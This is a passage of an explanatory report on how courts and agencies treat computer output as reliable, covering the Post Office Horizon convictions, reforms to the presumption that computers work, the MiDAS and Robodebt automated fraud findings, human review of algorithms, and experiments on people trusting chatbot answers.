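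Section 69 may also have protected defendants less than its wording suggests. In a reader's comment on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, someone who has worked on such evidence as an academic and expert witness since the early 1990s recalls many exceptions and arguments about who was qualified to vouch for a computer. In one well-known case, a store detective at Marks & Spencer did so. A store detective can say that the tills seemed to be working, but probably not whether their software had a bug.

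The barrister Paul Marshall calls the Commission's recommendation a "colossal" error. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, Marshall argues that the recommendation rested on two false beliefs: that the operator can see most computer errors, and that most errors come from what the operator typed in. If both were true, the presumption would be reasonable, because a defendant would usually know that something had gone wrong and could tell the court. But most computer failures are software failures, which can be invisible, as when a wrong account balance looks just like a correct one.

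Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption has applied since 2000. The Post Office had supported the repeal in its response to the Commission's consultation. Any organisation that prosecuted regularly would have found section 69 burdensome, and Horizon was not yet in use, so this support does not show bad faith. But at about the time the Post Office could begin prosecuting with Horizon's figures, it no longer had to show that the system worked.

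### How shortfalls became convictions

Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local Post Office branches, often alongside a shop. Horizon, the computer system that Fujitsu supplied from 1999, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If a branch held less, the shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money, that staff had made a mistake at the counter, or that Horizon's figure was wrong.

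The Post Office treated shortfalls as evidence of theft or fraud and brought the prosecutions itself. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Courts imprisoned some subpostmasters and fined others or confiscated their property. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that one of them, Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when a court sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

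In principle, once a subpostmaster produced some evidence that Horizon might have been faulty, the Post Office had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was working. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held almost all of the useful evidence. Subpostmasters could see their own branch's figures but not the software's error records, and people who do not know which records exist cannot easily ask a court to order their release. Evidence to the public inquiry has shown that the Post Office knew of bugs that subpostmasters could not have seen, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. Arbuthnot also told the Lords that Fujitsu had an office that altered subpostmasters' balances.

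A subpostmaster who looked only at one branch would also have had trouble telling a bug from theft by staff. Similar unexplained shortfalls at many branches would have pointed to a common cause, but only the Post Office could compare them all. This may be why the breakthrough came when a group of subpostmasters sued together. In *Bates v The Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser concluded in December 2019 that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Bentham's Gaze argues that the system's unreliability would not have come to light without this litigation.

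Horizon could produce false shortfalls, which cast doubt on any conviction that depended on its figures, so the judge did not have to decide which shortfalls were false. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent an unprecedented number of cases to appeal, and courts quashed more than 70 convictions over the next few years. Parliament quashed most of the rest through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, without waiting for each person to appeal.

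By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most of them were never convicted, since there were many times more recipients than convictions. Much of the damage from Horizon's errors happened without any court relying on the presumption that computers work.

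### Why a shortfall is weak evidence even from an accurate system

A court could accept that a computer almost always works and still be wrong to convict on its figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software produces monthly accounts for 14,000 branches and gets 99.99% of them right. It would get about 17 of the year's 168,000 accounts wrong. If each error created a false shortfall, and 20 real thefts a year each created a true one, nearly half of the 37 shortfalls would be false.

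This is the same base-rate effect that makes most alarms for a rare event false. The presumption concerns whether the computer was working, which in this example it nearly always was, but the court needs to know how likely the computer is to be right when it reports a shortfall.

The table shows how the result depends on the software's accuracy, with the number of thefts kept at 20 a year.

| Accounts that are right | False shortfalls per year | Share of shortfalls that are false |
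|---|---|---|
| **99.9%** | 168 | 89% |
| **99.99%** | 17 | 46% |
| **99.999%** | 1.7 | 8% |
| **99.9999%** | 0.17 | 0.8% |

English law does not put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt. But if a jury with no other evidence wanted to be 99% sure that a shortfall was real, the software would have to get no more than about one account in 830,000 wrong. A witness who called the system "robust" would tell the jury very little unless they could also give its error rate.

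Even a real shortfall may not be theft. If honest mistakes at the counter cause another 20 shortfalls a year, only 20 of the 57 shortfalls, or about 35%, involve theft. Unexplained deposits in a subpostmaster's bank account would make theft much more likely, and a thorough search that found no trace of the money should make it less likely.

Repeated shortfalls at one branch can be especially misleading, because software errors are often not random. A bug that appears when a branch has a poor connection, or carries out transactions in an unusual order, may keep appearing there. If the 17 errors did strike branches at random, two in the same year at the same branch would happen somewhere in the network only about once a century. An investigator who assumed this might conclude that a subpostmaster with two shortfalls must be a thief. But when the same bug may have caused both, treating each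 shortfall as separate evidence of theft is much like the radiologists' mistake of counting the same shadow twice.

### How much the presumption was to blame

Post Office Scandal, a blog that has followed the case closely, favours reform but says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a civil or criminal case involving a subpostmaster. If so, it is harder to argue that the presumption caused the convictions.

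The usual reply is that a presumption affects a trial even if nobody mentions it. The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable, so its lawyers had no reason to raise the subject. Under section 69, they would have needed some evidence of reliability before they could use Horizon's figures, and the defence could have questioned whoever gave it. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because a rule that removes the need for evidence mostly affects a trial by leaving questions unasked.

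However, the old rule, section 69, did not prevent similar injustices. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 about a postmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force, and Beamish blamed the conviction on computer evidence. Either the prosecution satisfied section 69 too easily or nobody insisted on it. Either way, people in the courtroom seem to have believed that the computer was right, even though the law did not require them to presume so.

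Judges also seem to have asked more of defendants than the presumption required. The Law Commission had expected courts to need "very little" from defendants who could not examine the machine. Beamish described the case of June Tooby, a postmistress who used Capture, an accounting program that preceded Horizon. She defended herself and explained to the judge why the computer was wrong, but the judge dismissed her argument without considering it. Under the rule as the Commission described it, an explanation like hers should at least have led the court to ask for proof that the computer was working properly.

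*Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a Ministry of Justice press release from January 2025, attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence rather than to the presumption. It adds that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court. This is true, but a prosecutor who has to show that a system is reliable must produce documents and witnesses, which makes concealment harder. The presumption was probably one of several causes. It would have done much less harm if the Post Office had disclosed the bugs, or if judges had taken subpostmasters' doubts about Horizon more seriously.

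### Options for reform

The simplest proposal is to restore section 69, which Baroness Chakrabarti sought to do in February 2026 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Levitt, the minister responding, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants but called the amendment too broad. She said courts now receive text messages, emails, medical records and driving-licence printouts every day, and requiring proof that every device was working could bring them "to a standstill". Ministers in this government and the last had made a similar objection in 2024. Baroness Kidron replied that the widespread use of computer evidence is all the more reason not to leave it above the law.

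Both points are persuasive, but Levitt's applies mainly to a rule that requires proof in every case. Bentham's Gaze raises a different problem with section 69, which calls for a yes or no answer to whether a computer was operating properly. All large programs contain bugs, some of which have never caused a visible error. An honest expert could list the known faults and say how the operator handled them, but could not promise that there were no others.

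Lord Arbuthnot and others proposed a more flexible rule in an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill in late 2024. A court could admit electronic evidence if nobody challenged the system's reliability, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that the system was reliable. To decide whether it was reliable, the court could consider the system's security, how the operator monitored and fixed errors, and whether an independent body had audited it. Undisputed text messages would need no proof of reliability, which largely resolves the objection about cost.

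The second of these three routes is the weak point, and one reader of Post Office Scandal called it a loophole. In 2005, a judge who believed that computers rarely fail might well have decided that nobody could reasonably challenge Horizon. The amendment left the conditions for reaching that conclusion to rules of court that did not yet exist, so its effect would have depended heavily on them.

Bentham's Gaze recommends a two-stage procedure, developed by Marshall and others, for cases where someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and its reliability matters to the outcome. In the first stage, the parties would search for existing documents about the system, including:

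- records of known bugs, their effects and what the operator did about them
- audit reports and the standards that the operator followed
- evidence that the operator handled error reports and software changes properly
- confirmation of an adequate search from someone with the authority and knowledge to give it

A closer examination would follow only if these documents were inadequate, showed poor management or many bugs, or revealed an error that might have affected the evidence. According to the briefing note, the first stage would cost little because any well-run system already has these records.

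This procedure fits the Horizon cases better than the other proposals do, since the Post Office knew of bugs that the defendants did not. A list of known errors would have given a subpostmaster something specific to compare with the branch's accounts, but it would not have revealed a bug that nobody had yet found. The procedure's value also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable grounds. If a subpostmaster must point to a particular fault before seeing the error records, the procedure has the same flaw as the presumption. If a subpostmaster need only deny taking the money and say that the accounts do not add up, many more defendants could use it, but prosecutors would have more work.

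Disclosure may also achieve little without money for experts. The expert witness who commented on Post Office Scandal warns that a party can resist requests by calling them irrelevant, confidential or too expensive, and that defendants on legal aid may struggle to find an expert to challenge the refusal. The witness gives the example of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French and Dutch investigators hacked. The French authorities refuse to reveal exactly how they obtained the messages, and prosecution experts accept that the data contain failures and inconsistencies. English courts have nonetheless admitted the messages and convicted many defendants.

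The Ministry of Justice has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The existing presumption would still cover what the ministry regards as evidence that a device merely records, including photographs, emails and breathalyser readings. That boundary is hard to draw, because a modern breathalyser does more than record; it has to convert a sensor's signal into a figure. In February 2026, Levitt mentioned a different limit, concentrating on cases where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. This seems the better approach, because the danger depends less on the type of device than on whether anything else supports its output.

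Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, argue that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated now that police use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities, for example to identify suspects. A face-matching system that wrongly matches one face in 1,000 may be working as its designers intended when it picks out an innocent person. The court would therefore need to know the system's error rate and how many people the police had compared with the image, rather than whether the system was working properly.

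### What followed the call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption from January to 15 April 2025 and promised to publish a summary "in due course". Ten months later, Levitt told the Lords that officials were still evaluating the evidence and declined to promise a government amendment to the Bill. Lord Thomas, a former senior judge, pointed out that courts had quickly issued directions on lawyers citing cases invented by AI, and saw no excuse for taking so long over computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, said that same month that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

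Chakrabarti returned in March with a new amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It set out three routes to admissibility, much like those in Arbuthnot's earlier proposal, and would have expressly abolished the presumption. After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot thought she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, instead of through legislation. Chakrabarti said that much would depend on the detail of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors, and withdrew the amendment.

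New rules could help considerably, particularly if they made prosecutors disclose known errors early. But Arbuthnot noted that they would not remove the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. He also asked for matching changes to the rules for civil cases, which the Criminal Procedure Rules do not cover. Kidron asked how defendants would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

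Arbuthnot also used the minister's own research to answer the claim that stricter rules would stop the courts from functioning. She had written to him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Criminal justice still functions in those countries. This is encouraging, but it does not show how closely their courts examine software in practice, and a test protocol treated as a formality might protect defendants no better than the store detective did.

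The Post Office has continued to defend older convictions. The first appeal by a Capture user reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, after the convicted person had died. According to Hansard, Beamish complained that the Post Office had chosen to oppose the appeal and said it seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong". Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe. In October, the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches had used before Horizon.

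### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts have considered a rule that would require a party offering some kinds of machine output as evidence to show that it is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by submitting a machine's output without an expert to explain it. To prevent this, proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

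The rule may not have helped the subpostmasters. The committee that drafted it had in mind evidence such as an AI's report that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, which is clearly a matter for an expert. A branch balance is closer to bookkeeping, and a court might well have treated Horizon's figures as ordinary business records. The four requirements are still a better test than section 69, because a court would consider whether the method was reliable and suited the facts of the case, instead of only whether the machine was operating properly.

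The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. In its comments, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the rule was too broad and could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other commenters thought it too narrow, because it would apply only when a party admitted that a machine had generated the evidence, and so would not help with deepfakes. In June 2026 the committee that oversees federal court rules decided not to recommend action for now and sent the proposal back for revision and further study.

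Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties who use AI-generated evidence in civil cases disclose which system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In November 2026 the proposal was awaiting approval from the province's attorney general.

Critics of Rule 707 also worried that it would favour parties who could afford technical experts. In the Horizon cases, the stronger party relied on the computer, so requiring that party to prove the system was reliable would have helped the weaker one. In the American committee's example, the party with the AI report could be an injured patient suing a hospital. The patient would have to pay for an expert on the AI system before the court would consider the report, while the hospital would only have to object.

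## Automated benefit-fraud decisions and human review

The Post Office had to persuade a court to convict a subpostmaster, but a benefits agency can often decide for itself that someone has committed fraud, demand the money back with a penalty, and leave the person to appeal. Software that makes these decisions can therefore do a lot of harm before anyone independent reviews them. Using simple programs in this way, an agency in Michigan falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and one in Australia raised false debts against hundreds of thousands.

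### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under financial pressure when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

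*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. When the system detected a discrepancy between employers' wage records and a claimant's eligibility, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly lied or concealed information to get benefits.

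Replying did not always help claimants, because certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

The questionnaire did not warn people that silence would lead to a fraud finding, and it gave no facts about the suspected fraud. After making a finding, usually at night, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other accused the claimant of misleading the agency, but neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had done so deliberately. A third document demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. If they did not pay,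 MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not reply. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. Many honest people would do the same, though it may have been careless.

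Silence is evidence of fraud only if fraudulent claimants are more likely than honest ones to ignore a questionnaire. Suppose that 10% of the claimants who receive one have committed fraud, and that they are twice as likely as honest claimants to ignore it. Silence would then raise the chance of fraud from 10% to about 18%, but the agency treated silence as proof.

### How often the findings were wrong

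Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found the system was wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) put the number of cases reviewed at 22,427. In such cases, an official who automatically cleared everyone would have been right far more often than the system.

The 93% figure applies to cases that MiDAS decided automatically. Government Technology reports that about 28,000 other findings had some human involvement and a lower but still significant error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says staff had reversed about 47.5% of those they had reviewed so far that year.

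The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The reported figures are hard to reconcile. If 93% of the first 22,427 findings were wrong, about 81% of the rest would also have to be wrong for the overall rate to be 85%, far above the interim figure of 47.5%. The final count included more cases, and the agency may have become more willing to reverse findings. By any of these counts, the system's accusations were a very poor indicator of fraud.

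A fraud finding can be wrong even when the data mismatch behind it is real. The mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a claimant reporting the wrong week's wages, just as a real shortfall at a Post Office branch can. MiDAS could have been good at finding discrepancies and still have been wrong nearly every time it classified one as fraud.

Human involvement was sometimes slight. Staff who decided cases themselves applied the same fixed rules, called "logic trees", as the computer, so they also had to find fraud when a claimant did not reply. In one case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the records had the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, beside steps taken seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

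CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. Under its proposal, however, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the system. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, though that reluctance looks sensible in hindsight.

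### Warnings and lawsuits

According to the District Court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she was unaware of any issues beyond an occasional "hiccup". She stopped the automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

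The following month, the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system could not make a fraud finding, which required a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to respond. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November, the department formally concluded that the agency had broken the regulations.

Michigan settled an early federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

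Compensation took longer. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which had begun seven years earlier. The state's Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the case could include only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court ruled that these people could seek damages under the state constitution. Carr reports that a court approved the settlement in January 2024 and that it covered about 3,000 people, although MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000. Some of those accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime.

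Cahoo and others sued agency supervisors and contractors in federal court, with less success. The District Court found that the agency's forms did not properly inform people of the fraud accusations. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (Sutton, 2023), the appeals court ruled for the two remaining supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of "clearly established law". Only four plaintiffs remained by then, and the state had not immediately deprived any of them of benefits. The ruling concerned the supervisors' liability to these four people, so it does not show that the system was accurate.

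### Robodebt and averaged incomes

CSG also recommended that Michigan spread a claimant's earnings evenly over time if neither the employer nor the claimant provided credible figures. Australia's government made a similar assumption on a much larger scale in Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from the mid-2010s until 2019.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

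Suppose, to simplify the rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly claims A$500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The scheme averages his A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, an income that would entitle him to only A$75. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills him A$5,525, although he owes nothing.

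Averaging income works for people who earn the same amount all year. But people often claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people most likely to need benefits. The errors were also predictable, since testing the calculation on someone who had worked for only half the year would have revealed the problem.

Before Robodebt, officials were expected to get missing details from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old, and those who did not respond or could not find them could receive a debt based on their average income. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

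Both agencies treated the machine's inference as correct unless the citizen could disprove it, much as English courts presume that computers work. In Michigan, claimants who said they had made an honest mistake could still be found to have committed fraud. In Australia, the agency could give an annual average more weight than the fortnightly earnings people had reported at the time, although only the reported figures matched how the benefit worked.

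### Call workers who departed from wrong scores

People are better able to correct a machine when they have other evidence and the authority to use it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on data such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

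Some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for information the county had. When the researchers recalculated the scores, they found that most of those the workers had seen were right or nearly right.

The tool affected workers' decisions. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of cases that should have had the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. But they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, investigating 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

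Workers did better when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good, because more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in the same range. Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

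These results do not show that workers recognized a software fault. Someone who judged each case partly on the call and the family's records would depart from wrong scores more often without suspecting a fault. A "correct" score here means the one the model should have displayed, which could still misjudge the danger to a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to other evidence was a key reason for the result. Workers heard the call, which the program did not use, and could look up the family's records directly. Even if the program had wrongly counted a family's past involvement with welfare services as zero, workers could still read the real history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

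The program did not explain its scores, and it is hard to say whether an explanation would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the original records. The study used past decisions, so the researchers could not test any of these factors separately.

### Whether human review is a good remedy

Many governments rely on human review to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, although most evidence suggests they can't.

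An agency can easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. A right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then they may have suffered harm.

Giving officials real discretion does not solve the problem either. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defines meaningful review.

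Green also objects that these rules make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because having a reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors blame frontline staff for errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get approval through public review before using it.

Green acknowledges the Allegheny hotline study as a counterexample but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful about human review. They argue that technical faults are always a risk and that agencies should make it easier for people to find and correct them. The two positions overlap, because Green's proposal would allow human review where an agency can show that it works, and the Allegheny results are the kind of evidence an agency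 could use.

More recent experiments give some support to Green's pessimism. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people were poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. But tasks such as spotting deepfakes are very different from investigating a benefit claim, where a reviewer can call the claimant or the employer and get information that the computer does not have.

Green's argument is also weaker for very inaccurate systems. Much of the evidence against overriding comes from algorithms that outperform people, such as the models in the forecasting experiments. When 93% of a system's findings are wrong, as in the Michigan review, the break-even ratio is less than 0.08, and even a reviewer who overrode findings at random would improve the decisions. Reviewers who had to apply the system's own rules could not improve them in this way. Cases with some human involvement had a lower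 error rate, which could be because review helped, but those cases may also have differed in other ways.

No agency should run such a system, with or without reviewers, but Michigan's director said she did not know how badly it was performing. Careful investigation of even 50 randomly chosen findings would probably have shown that more than 40 were wrong. Human review can therefore help measure a system's error rate, even if reviewers are poor at correcting individual decisions. It can also give people a chance to answer an accusation, which the Department of Labor required regardless of how accurate the system was.

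### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in public services. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

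In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although over-reliance happens in the organizations that use the systems and depends partly on how those organizations work. A separate article requires these organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The awareness duty would also be difficult to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right decision, and many public decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

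Awareness of over-reliance may not help reviewers much on its own, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled even physicians trained in AI. It may also lead reviewers to reject more outputs, both right and wrong, and Article 14 does not mention the risk of rejecting correct ones.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system and when it first came into use:

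| High-risk AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| **New systems for listed sensitive uses, including public benefits** | From 2 December 2027 |
| **New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices** | From 2 August 2028 |
| **Systems already in use by the relevant date** | Only after a significant change in design |
| **Systems already in use by that date and intended for public authorities** | After a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

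A benefits agency that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, if the system's design stays much the same. The 2026 regulation also relaxed organizations' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support staff's AI literacy.

Even after these dates, Article 14 might not cover systems like MiDAS or Robodebt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could still apply, since it restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" whether or not they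 involve AI. But Green considers this type of rule the easiest to evade, because an agency might satisfy it by having an official approve each decision without investigating it.

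## Chatbots that warn they can make mistakes

Chatbot companies usually place a short notice near the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it doesn't give an error rate or identify which answers are most likely to be wrong. Someone who fully believes it can still expect the next answer to be right, and people in recent experiments mostly behaved as if they expected this.

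### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. A puzzle of this kind might ask the price of a pen if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. The obvious answer is $1, but the right one is 50 cents.

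In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the same page and could choose whether to use it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation in both cases.

Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If people did as well on those as the group without the chatbot, they solved about 19% of the puzzles on which they received a wrong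 answer.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates it, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable, since chatbots normally do well on familiar puzzles like these and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong about half the time.

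### When the overrides would help

In the first experiment, people overrode 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they were about 2.8 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Overriding at those rates improves accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time.

Even that figure holds only if everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. Across the three experiments, about 27% of those who rejected a wrong answer gave another wrong answer. With the same share in the first experiment, overriding would help only if the chatbot were right less than about 67% of the time. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people who overrode its answers at these rates would be right about 85% of the time.

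The other two experiments tested whether time pressure, or rewards combined with feedback, changed how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The last column of the table again assumes that people who reject a wrong answer find the right one.

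| Experiment and condition | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Ratio | Overriding helps if the chatbot is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 7.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 | 73% of the time |
| **Second, no time limit** | 19.7% | 25.4% | 1.3 | 56% |
| **Second, 30 seconds** | 32.6% | 27.7% | 0.8 | 46% |
| **Third, no rewards or feedback** | 12.4% | 20.0% | 1.6 | 62% |
| **Third, rewards and feedback** | 7.8% | 42.3% | 5.4 | 84% |

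Under time pressure, people overrode right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, and some apparent overrides may have come from people who ran out of time.

Combining monetary rewards with feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people overrode. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and the experiment did not test the rewards and the feedback separately.

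The last column can't be used to predict how people would respond to a more accurate chatbot. Participants who received feedback could learn that this chatbot was often wrong, and they would probably have overridden fewer answers of both kinds if it had rarely been wrong.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

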